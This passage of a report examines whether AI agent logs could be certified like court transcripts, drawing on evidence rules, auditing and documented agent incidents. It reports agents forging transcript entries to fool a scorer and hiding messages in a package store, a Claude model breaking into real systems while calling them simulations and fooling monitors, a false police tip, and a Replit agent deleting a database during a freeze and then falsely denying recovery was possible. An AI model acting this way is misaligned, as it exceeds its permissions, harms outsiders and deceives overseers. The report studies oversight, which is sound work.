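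An agent log, even of a single action, could be authenticated under Rule 902(13) or Rule 902(14). An engineer at the shop could certify under Rule 902(13) that the harness accurately logs tool calls. A technician could certify under Rule 902(14) that the copy in court has the same hash as the file on the shop's server. If an employee had edited that file before the technician copied it, the hashes would still match.

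Neither rule requires the qualified person to hold a licence or to be independent of the operator. Their certificate also proves less than a reporter's. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity, which has a significantly lower threshold than reliability, and does not assure reliability. A log certifier could use these rules to get a log admitted, and the reconciliation would then help the court decide how much to rely on it.

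The committee is also preparing a rule on evidence fabricated with generative AI. A party challenging an item would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering it would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, even if it came with a Rule 902 certificate. The draft covers text, so it could apply to a forged agent log, and checkpoints filed before the dispute would be strong evidence that a challenged log was authentic. But Furman reports that the committee does not think the rule is needed yet. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen said they had dealt with the problem.

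### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

Proposed Rule 707 addresses AI evidence that resembles an expert's opinion but is offered without an expert. One example is a program's report on how similar two artworks are. If a human expert gave that opinion, the court would test whether their methods were reliable. Rule 707 would apply the same test to the program, so that nobody could avoid it by offering the output without an expert.

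The proposed rule is not in force. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, wanted a rule now because parties were already using machine-generated evidence, especially in criminal cases. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the proposed rule redundant because existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis.

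On 7 May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule but decided not to publish the new version, and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Any version was then more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). By early November, the judiciary was "inching toward mothballing" its work on AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

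Even if courts adopted Rule 707, it probably would not cover an ordinary log of single actions. The entry `cancel_order A-119` records an event and contains no expert opinion. The rule's first draft applied to "machine-generated" evidence, but many commenters found that too broad, and the new draft applies to the products of artificial intelligence. That puts the log further outside the rule, because conventional code in the harness writes it. But the rule could well apply if the shop offered an AI model's conclusion from the log that the agent had mistaken two orders for duplicates, and no expert testified.

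But the draft would give courts a reason to ask for good logs. Under its explanatory note, judges should consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can audit its output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system.

### Assurance practitioners, notaries and forensic examiners

ISAE 3000 is the international standard that accountants use to check claims other than historical financial statements, such as a company's reported carbon emissions. Before accepting the work, the accountant asks whether suitable criteria exist for judging the claim and whether the evidence can be obtained. After testing the claim, the accountant gives an opinion on it. Zhao and co-authors adapted their method for checking claims about agents from these conditions, though they say their verdicts are not assurance opinions.

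ISAE 3000 could cover a claim about logs of single actions, but it contains no criteria written for agent logs. Practitioners also plan their work around errors large enough to matter to the report's readers. One missing refund in 1,240 might not affect a practitioner's opinion, even if that refund caused the dispute. The draft certificate is closer to what accountants call agreed-upon procedures, in which they carry out specified checks and report what they found without giving an opinion.

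A notary checks a signer's identity and watches them sign, or has them swear that a statement is true. Notarizing the log certifier's certificate would make it harder for someone else to forge. But notaries do not vouch for what a document says, so the notary would not be confirming the actions in the log.

A digital forensic examiner copies data from a computer, uses hashes to show that the copy is exact, analyses it and often testifies about it. This work covers logs of single actions and is the closest existing job to a certifier who arrives after an incident. An examiner may recover entries that someone deleted from the shop's disk, which reconciliation cannot do. However, one side in a dispute usually hires the examiner, and the US has no national licence that an examiner could lose for dishonest work.

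### AI auditors

No US licence exists for AI auditors either. In 2025 ISACA, an association for computer-system auditors, introduced a credential called Advanced in AI Audit for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. It tests general knowledge of AI risks and audit methods, but it does not license anyone to certify a log, and people can call themselves AI auditors without it. Desai wrote in November 2026 that the industry still needed clearer expectations about assessors' qualifications.

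Some services now test agents directly. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, a company that sets a standard for AI agents, have announced a joint service. According to Desai, it combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. The service could show that the shop's agent usually refuses improper refunds, but it would not certify that the log of a particular refund was accurate or complete.

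The largest new demand for AI auditors comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they access computer systems in unintended ways
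- an internal team that checks those controls
- an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, says the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

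Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Another auditor's article in Federal News Network, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), says in its full title that the accord "needs rules for people like me". Both writers' firms could gain business from stricter rules, but the gap they describe is real. A California court reporter has to meet published requirements before taking a deposition, whereas a company that signed the accord can choose an auditor by its own standards.

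The published commitments do not mention logs of single actions. An auditor might read some logs to test whether a company's controls work, but would then report to the company's board on the controls, not the logs. The accord applies to companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. The online shop has not signed it, so even if the supplier of its model passed an audit, nobody would have checked whether the shop's own harness recorded every refund.

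## Whether the argument from court reporting to agent logs holds

The case for certifying agent logs as courts certify transcripts rests on four premises:

1. A disputed record earns trust when the person who made it is competent, disinterested, present at the events and answerable for mistakes.
2. Licensing and certification give court reporters these qualities.
3. Interested parties write agent logs.
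4. A credentialed certifier could supply the qualities that agent logs lack.

If all four are true, a certified log deserves more trust than an uncertified one.

Figuera (2026) makes part of this argument in *Notarized Agents*. Figuera says that wherever the truth of a record matters, someone who was present but independent of the parties writes it. Figuera's examples range from witnesses who sealed Mesopotamian clay contracts about 5,000 years ago to notaries and court reporters. But Figuera concludes that the services an agent uses should sign receipts, not that a licensed person should examine the log. The historical examples support keeping an independent record at least as well as they support creating a new profession.

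### Whether trust depends on who made the record

Figuera's history is oversimplified. Two of its examples are account books, which companies keep themselves, and lab technicians, who usually work for the lab whose results they record. People trust these records partly because an outsider can check them.

The person who makes the record doesn't always have to be present either. Guerrero, ruling on California's shortage of reporters, wrote that courts do not technically need a reporter to make an accurate record, because they have been able to record audio for decades. In the 1983 federal experiment, typists who had never been in the courtroom, working from audio recorded there, produced more accurate transcripts than the reporters who had been present.

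Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, explains trust in an aircraft's flight recorder similarly. People can trust the recorder without anyone taking notes in the cockpit because parties other than the airline build it, seal it, and control who opens and reads it.

A maker with all four qualities can still get the record wrong. The Philadelphia reporters who misunderstood African American English had passed their exams, had no stake in what was said and heard it clearly. The reporter's mistake in *Carter* was discovered because the judge had his own notes and the shorthand still existed. Finding such mistakes requires something to check the record against, which the premise leaves out. The premise gives courts a good reason to presume that a record is correct until someone shows otherwise, but it does not describe what every trustworthy record must have.

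### What a licence contributes

A reporter's licence is evidence of competence, because the reporter passed a dictation test, and it makes the reporter answerable to a board. The reporter's disinterest and presence don't depend on the licence. Federal Rule 28(c) bars people with a stake in the case from taking depositions whether or not they hold a licence, and a court or a party arranges for the reporter to be in the room.

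A new licence for log certifiers would therefore not be enough. Lawmakers would also have to bar people with a stake in the incident from certifying its logs, and give certifiers a right to see the records. Without that right, an operator could refuse access to even a highly qualified certifier.

Log certifiers could be easier to hold to account than court reporters in one respect. A wrong word in a transcript is hard to spot, but a second certifier could match the refunds again using the first one's copies of the records, and would probably find any refunds the first had missed.

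### Who has a stake in an agent log

The claim that interested parties write agent logs is largely right. Sokolov writes that "the witness is also the suspect." Figuera compared seven other systems that sign records of agents' actions and found none in which the service receiving a request signs the record as Figuera proposes. That finding may be slightly harsh, because Figuera also says that one of them, Signet, lets the server that runs a tool sign its responses. A planned version of Pipelock, another of the seven, would have an independent third party sign, but it had not been released by May 2026.

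The online shop has a stake in what its log shows, but it normally wants the log to be accurate because its engineers use it to find faults. Its interest changes when a customer complains. This is a good reason to file checkpoints from the first day, since they commit the shop to the log's contents before it knows which entries will embarrass it.

An agent may also try to falsify its own log. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages and attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed about 1,300 of their transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they researched ways to tamper with them. Some made a transcript show one command when a different one had run. More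 than 7 percent of the transcripts contained such false entries. The false entries that METR found were small tests and easy to spot.

A court reporter would face the same problem if a witness could type on the stenotype machine. A log therefore has to be protected from both the agent and the operator, but an agent may be able to tamper with a harness that runs on the same computer.

### Whether a certifier would have a skill to test

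Court reporters are tested on how fast they can turn speech into text. Agent logs are text from the start, so there is no equivalent test for the people who certify them, and without one their credential might seem meaningless.

The best reply is that checking a log takes a different skill, closer to an auditor's. To find out whether the transcripts covered the incident, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the action that had written each one. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. But most transcripts were missing a little of their agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset, so METR estimated that it had only a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the message board. A careless examiner might have checked that the right agents were included without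 checking that each transcript was complete, and an exam could test for that mistake.

Agent logs are hard to examine. Many of the transcripts METR studied ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the agents' messages were hard to interpret out of context. METR had to give most of the analysis to other AI agents, which made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

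The AI agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A qualified and independent certifier could still depend on an AI reader that is neither. Ordinary software can match refunds by reference number, so the problem mainly affects certifiers who try to interpret a log as well as reconcile it.

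### Whether anyone could be present

A court reporter hears what everyone else in the room hears and can interrupt when a word is unclear. In the OpenAI incident, roughly 1,200 agents used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, too many for any person to follow as they were sent.

Software that a certifier controls could be present instead, and it could do better than a reporter on the routes it covers. A gateway can hold each request until it has saved a copy, so no refund goes out through it without a record, whereas a reporter can interrupt only after noticing that something was inaudible.

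This reply is weak because agents may find routes nobody thought to cover. OpenAI's agents left their messages in a store of software packages, which they had permission to use only for installing programs. Some also shared files through outside services. A gateway on email and payments would have recorded none of this. Unlike a court reporter, who hears whatever anyone says aloud in the room, a certifier can record only what passes through the routes someone anticipated.

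### Whether anyone would challenge the log

Both sides in a lawsuit hear the testimony, and each has a reason to object to a mistake in the transcript that hurts its case. But a customer whose order a shop's AI agent cancelled has never seen the log and can't tell what is missing from it.

A certifier could read the log as critically as an opponent would, though without an injured customer's motivation. The customer can also check the log against their own emails and bank statements, but only if the law lets them see the relevant entries.

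A witness reviewing a deposition can compare the transcript with what they remember saying, but a model asked whether its log is right has no separate memory of the events to compare with it. Unlike replaying a court recording, which gives the same words every time, running the model again doesn't settle whether the log is right. Sokolov points out that models often choose their words partly at random, so the same input may produce a different output.

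Running the model can still show how it tends to behave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. In the OpenAI review, METR read transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. A certifier would need at least the transcripts, while someone investigating the cause would also need to run the models and interview staff.

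### Who would pay the certifier

An operator that pays for a certificate can choose a more lenient certifier next time, which tempts certifiers to be lenient. Private court reporters face a similar temptation to favor a side that may hire them repeatedly, but the other side sat through the deposition and would complain about a slanted transcript. A certifier of agent logs needs stricter rules than a reporter does because there is no such opponent to object.

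Removing the fee would not be enough. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its review, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI agreed to the seven questions in advance and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property in limiting the public version to 30. METR paraphrased some of the others and stated that the text notes any other removal by OpenAI that was important to the conclusions.

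METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It worried that its review might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and it admits that this worry affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for the admission. But the admission shows that investigators who need a developer's invitation have a reason to be tactful even when they are unpaid.

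A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for the report *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted a neutral party to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has to US transport accidents. The commenter suggested that if companies did not agree to this, legislation should require it after sufficiently serious incidents.

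Having a regulator or court choose the certifier and bill the operator would deal with the conflict of interest better than a ban on fees, as long as the amount did not depend on the findings. The certifier could withhold passwords and customers' names from the public version, but the operator could not veto the conclusions. Until a law creates such a system, operators will probably choose their own certifiers, and readers should treat the certificate as evidence from someone the operator could replace.

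### How a certificate could mislead

OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave METR were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence to the contrary. But agents had falsified entries in some of the transcripts, and most had gaps, so the attestation did not show that they were accurate or complete.

A certificate for an agent log could mislead people in the same way. If the certifier wrote only that every hash matched, a busy reader might conclude that the log was accurate. The draft certificate for the shop is meant to prevent this by stating each check and its limits separately.

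Sokolov proposes a shorter version of the same idea, with two verdicts on each action. The first is on permission, and can be authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. The second is on the computer that produced the record, which is "attested" if its hardware measurement matches the approved software, "contested" if it doesn't, and "expired" if the measurement is out of date. A refund could therefore be authorised but contested. An investigator would then know that the record shows permission for the refund, but that the shop may not have been running the software it claimed.

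Sokolov tested this on a software imitation of a security chip. The test labelled a valid measurement as attested, a changed one as contested and a reused one as expired, and it rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine measurement. Because it used an invented agent record and a stand-in for the model, the test shows that the checks work together but doesn't show that real hardware would resist an attack.

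Careful wording may not help readers who remember only that the log was "certified". Researchers could test this by giving two groups of mock jurors the same incomplete log, with a certificate listing the gap for only one group, and comparing how many in each group assume the missing entry never existed. If the certificate made jurors more credulous even though it listed the gap, the objection would be serious.

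### Too few certifiers and too many secrets

California's courts promised a reporter to litigants who could not afford one, but had so few reporters that Guerrero called the guarantee "illusory". A rule that only certified logs count as evidence could likewise leave people without the record they need. METR's review of one incident took three people six days at OpenAI's offices and used $400,000 of computing. An injured customer could not pay for such a review, and might find nobody to hire.

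The sensible response is to leave uncertified logs usable and use certifiers only for serious or disputed incidents. California's courts now do something similar when they record a hearing because no reporter is available.

Privacy is a harder problem, because each certifier is another person who could leak the secrets in a log. Court reporters also hear secrets, and a board can discipline them for revealing any. A certifier could check hashes without reading the entries, but would need to see the customer and the amount to match a refund.

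Figuera proposes encrypting the receipts, but this solves only part of the problem. The public log still shows which service signed each receipt and a code derived from the agent's access token, so an outsider might see that the same agent had dealt with a cancer clinic eleven times. Encryption also means that nobody can read the old receipts if the owner loses the private key.

Secrecy is also one of the better arguments for having a certifier, because a trusted person can examine records the public cannot see and report whether they support the operator's account. OpenAI, for example, was willing to show METR's investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts that it would not have published.

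### What a certifier could state about written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they act. In an agent log, this text looks like a witness's explanation, and people often treat it as one. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems treated a chain of thought as a way to interpret the model.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. Young then checked whether the models' reasoning acknowledged the hints that changed their answers. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best. The exact figures are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points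 apart.

A simpler keyword count in the same study found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. An operator that keeps an agent's closing messages and deletes its reasoning may therefore lose the more candid text.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found mismatches on ordinary prompts, in a fairly small share of responses.

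The strongest evidence for reasoning texts is in METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR objected that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. It gave models maths questions they could not solve, along with clues that took some working out. In 21,272 runs where a model could not have used the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

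In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". The model's reasoning falsely attributes the multiplication to a dream, then works out 16 and adds 7 to get 23, so a reader can still follow how the model got from the clue to the answer. An AI detector given such texts caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 percent of those that did not. METR had prompted the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. METR still advises against taking the reasoning at face value.

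In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) also found that leading models' reasoning was easy to follow and usually contained what a person would need to reach the same answer. They say that this measures models' default behaviour, and that models that try to evade monitoring need separate tests.

These results are compatible. An agent that spent an hour planning to steal customer data would probably have had to write down much of the plan. The shop's agent could decide that order A-119 was a duplicate without writing anything, so a sentence giving that reason might have had little to do with the decision.

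Even when the reasoning did matter, it is hard to tell which part. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the chance after the text so far, s, and Q is the chance once the model has added step a. To estimate both, the researchers ran the model 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model began two steps with "Alternatively, maybe" and looked for an error in each. One step did not change the chance, while the other raised it from about 52 to 94 percent, a difference (A) of 0.42. AI judges that saw only the text picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best achievable score. The study mostly used small models on maths problems, but it still gives a certifier good reason not to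 mark one sentence as the cause.

Persuasive reasoning can also sway the reader. In the Hugging Face review, METR found that its AI analysts often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One analyst summarised a malicious code submission, which an agent had made using stolen credentials and an innocent-looking description, without making clear that it was deceptive.

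Reasoning texts may also become less useful. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over their written reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide things there. By 10 November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that some kinds of training can increase this control, and that better underlying models can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Britain's AI Security Institute has seen a similar trend in its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some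 faster than they expected.

A certifier can't tell from a log how a model's training shaped its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought to the reward function, which scores a model's output during training. The error affected three Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time. If the score depends on the reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. The certifier would know about such an error only if the supplier disclosed it.

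The log may not contain the model's own reasoning. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* notes that several recent Claude models, and all the GPT and Gemini models it covers, show users only a summary of it. A certificate should therefore make clear which kind of text the log contains. With the raw text and good evidence of its source, a certifier could write: "The model produced this text before it called `cancel_order`." With a summary, they could write only: "The harness received this text from the model's supplier as a summary of the model's reasoning." In both cases they should add that they have not determined whether the text explains the action.

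A court reporter certifies what a witness said, not whether it was true, and a certified log does much the same for a model's account of itself. But a court has some reason to believe a witness who swore an oath and can face cross-examination and prosecution for perjury, and none of those safeguards support the model's account.

### The argument that survives

All four premises need changes:

1. A disputed record deserves a presumption of accuracy when interested parties did not control how it was made, a competent and answerable person vouches for it, and others can check the material behind it. That person need not have been present if reliable equipment was.
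2. Licensing gives court reporters a tested minimum of competence and makes them answerable. Their disinterest and presence depend on other rules.
3. The operator's software writes most agent logs, and the operator has a stake in them once something goes wrong. The agent may also be able to falsify them.
4. A certifier could supply an independent comparison and take responsibility for it, provided that outside records exist and the operator can neither refuse access nor control the findings. The certifier could not recover events that nobody recorded or establish why a model acted.

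The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that a certified log deserves more trust on the points the certifier checked against records that neither the operator nor the agent controls. For the shop, those points would include refunds, because the payment company keeps its own history, but not files deleted from the shop's computer, because only the harness records those.

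## Two agent incidents reviewed with and without a certified log

Neither incident below involved a log certifier, so what one would have added is a matter of judgment. In July 2026 a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and no one read Anthropic's record of it for ten weeks. A year earlier, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer immediately asked the agent whether the data could be restored, and the agent gave a wrong answer.

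### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In an automated Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 thought up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of the killer.

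Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or submitting anything "destructive". According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A complete log would show what the model sent, but readers could still disagree about whether a false murder tip counts as destructive.

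The dates come from ABC News and from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which draws on police statements:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in a transcript and ends the test | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 8 October | The police meet Anthropic | 82 |
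| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report and the police publish a statement | 83 |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic said it told them as soon as its technical review was complete.

Anthropic had held the transcript of the test since the first night, and the police had held the tip itself. The tip had gone to spam, and no investigator had seen it. Officers found it in the website's records once they knew to look, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Neither the model nor Anthropic controlled the police record, so it independently confirmed that the tip had arrived.

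The model had left the name and contact fields blank, so the police had an anonymous message with no obvious sign that software had written it. Anthropic's transcript identified the sender, but nobody had read it.

### Seventy-two days unread

The main problem in Philadelphia was that no one read the transcript soon enough. Nobody has suggested that anyone altered it or that part of it was missing, and a hash chain or an outside checkpoint would have protected it without bringing it to anyone's attention. Another nine days passed after Anthropic found the tip, and better logging would not have shortened that delay either.

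A stenotype reporter has to hear every word to take it down, but a test harness can store millions of transcripts that no one ever opens. In that respect, an automated test is much like an unattended recording. In the Bothell assault trial, ten days passed before anyone discovered that the court's equipment was recording nothing. Anthropic's equipment was working, but discovery of the problem took seven times as long.

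Anthropic found the tip to a police department through a review of old transcripts that began in July. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that the review started with cybersecurity tests and then widened to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Reviewers looked first for incidents as severe as the break-ins Anthropic had already reported, and later for milder cases. That order was sensible, but it delayed the search for cases like the tip.

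The number of transcripts helps explain the wait. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The search for similar cases covered about 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out those with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the remaining 9.2 million. A person who read one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read those 9.2 million and about 4,000 years to read the full set. A minute per transcript is optimistic, since the test runs behind the four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

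Automated reading can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and that set included the fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic discovered the missing set in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, so the incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

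The software can also be misled by the text it reads. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the most serious of the four incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to treat its actions as posing no real risk.

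The Philadelphia tip probably called for a much simpler tool. A short program could have listed every form the agent submitted to an outside website and alerted an engineer whenever the site belonged to a police force or government agency. It would not have needed to interpret the model's reasoning.

Anthropic has since moved towards checking actions as they happen. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks suspicious tool calls before they run, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier looks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. It might not have stopped the tip in the Philadelphia test, which seems to have given the model internet access on purpose, since the task was to use live web pages. Anthropic says newer tools blocked every case in its October report, according to Rijo, and it has switched off live internet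 access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that the monitoring is reliable.

Reading the transcripts late may have had consequences beyond the tip. Agents in Anthropic's tests also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August, according to press reports that Novaknown cites. The department processed none of them. If someone had read either the May transcript or the July one within a week, Anthropic might have restricted form submissions before August.

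It also helped that the transcript still existed. Under Anthropic's 2025 default of keeping customers' data for 30 days, the July transcript would have been deleted in mid-August, six weeks before anyone looked for it. The police would still have had the anonymous tip, but nobody could have traced it.

### What a certifier would have added in Philadelphia

A certifier who starts work only after someone notices an incident could not have shortened the first 72 days, because nobody knew about the tip until 28 September. They might have shortened the next nine days if their terms required them to warn affected outsiders immediately, though a rule requiring Anthropic to do so would have had the same effect.

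A certifier who monitored the test as it ran could have caught the tip that night, or held the form back, if the monitoring covered form submissions. But an Anthropic employee with the same alert could have done this just as well, so the certifier's licence and signature would have added little to the benefit of having someone on watch.

Once the tip was known, a certifier could have matched Anthropic's transcript to the police record. This would have settled small points, such as whether the model wrote "during that same time period", as ABC News quotes it, or left out "same", as Bot Mutiny and Novaknown do. But the two parties already agree on the substance, so the public would have learned almost nothing new from a certificate that the tip was sent.

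The certifier's checks would have been more useful where the public has only Anthropic's word. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the behaviour into four categories and states that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". As Rijo notes, it doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour occurred. If Anthropic had a separate record of outgoing traffic, a certifier could have taken the full list of runs from the web-page test and matched every form submission in the transcripts to that record. This would have shown whether the Philadelphia tip was the only message of its kind.

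The date of discovery also depends on Anthropic's account, because the company told the police that it had found the tip on 28 September. A log of who opened which transcript, and when, could confirm the date. In a dispute over whether a company reacted quickly enough, this log may matter as much as the log of the agent's actions.

The January incident, which the search missed, gives the best evidence that an outside examiner can help. Anthropic found the missing set of transcripts while collecting transcripts for METR, before METR had examined them. A certifier who asked for every transcript from a test, and compared the number received with the number of runs, could have a similar effect. METR's agreement with Anthropic also gives it wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs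 for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. It covers the four break-ins, and neither Anthropic nor the police have announced an outside review of the tip.

An independent record already existed, but it did not reveal the incident because the police had no reason to connect an anonymous message with Anthropic. Having the test software attach the company's name to everything it submitted would have been much more useful, because the police could then have contacted Anthropic in July, provided that someone checked the spam folder. A signed receipt from the tip website would also have helped only if Anthropic had read it.

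Neither a certificate nor a further record would have changed the instructions that let the model submit forms. The spam flag kept the tip from detectives, and officials haven't explained why the site applied it.

They would not have established what the model was trying to do either. According to Novaknown, Anthropic says Claude "appears to have only been producing example content". That may be right, but Anthropic recently had to withdraw a similar explanation. On 30 July it said Claude had apparently attacked real systems because Claude believed they were part of a simulation. By September Anthropic had concluded it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

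Anthropic changed its mind because of a set of experiments that a certifier with only a log could not have run. Researchers edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted it from points within the transcript. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Nobody has published a similar experiment on the Philadelphia tip.

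### The deleted database at Replit

Replit's agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent part of July 2025 building an app with it and described the experiment on X. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the app's live database on the ninth day, after he had declared a freeze and told it to change nothing without permission. The database held details of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

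Lemkin asked the agent what had happened and posted screenshots of its replies. The agent wrote that it had run a database command without permission, that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, and that a rollback could not restore the data.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on X on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database, as it had admitted, and called this unacceptable. The agent's claim that a rollback would not work was false. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back, and Masad wrote that Replit kept backups from which a customer could restore a whole project with one click. He added that the agent had not had access to the right internal documents, which suggests that it was guessing when it ruled out a rollback.

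Nobody can check the claim about panic in the same way. It reads like a person's excuse, and a model can produce that kind of sentence whether or not anything like panic affected its choice of command. News stories that repeated the claim as the cause relied on the weakest available record.

Replit held better records than Lemkin did. Its platform would normally log the commands that the agent ran, and its backups held the data as it stood before the deletion. A backup can't show who deleted something or why, but restoring it answered Lemkin's most urgent question more directly than any log could have. Lemkin's screenshots were independent of Replit and would have made it hard for the company to deny that its agent had given a false answer, but they captured only what the agent had displayed.

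The main facts came out within days because the person who lost the data was using the app at the time and complained in public. The false answer was still dangerous, because a more trusting customer might have started rebuilding the database by hand and let the backup expire.

### What would have helped Replit's customer

A certifier would have arrived too late to help with the recovery, because a business that has lost its live data needs it back within hours. Trying the backup is faster than having the log examined.

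Afterwards, a certifier could have put the events in order. If the agent's queries did come back empty before it ran the command, something else may have emptied the database first. The platform's logs should show whether the empty queries or the command came first, and whether the freeze instruction was still in the text that the harness sent to the model at that point. A certifier could also have compared the restored database with an earlier export to check that every record had returned. These findings would have mattered in a lawsuit over lost data. Replit admitted the deletion and offered a refund, so there were fewer disputed facts for a certifier to resolve.

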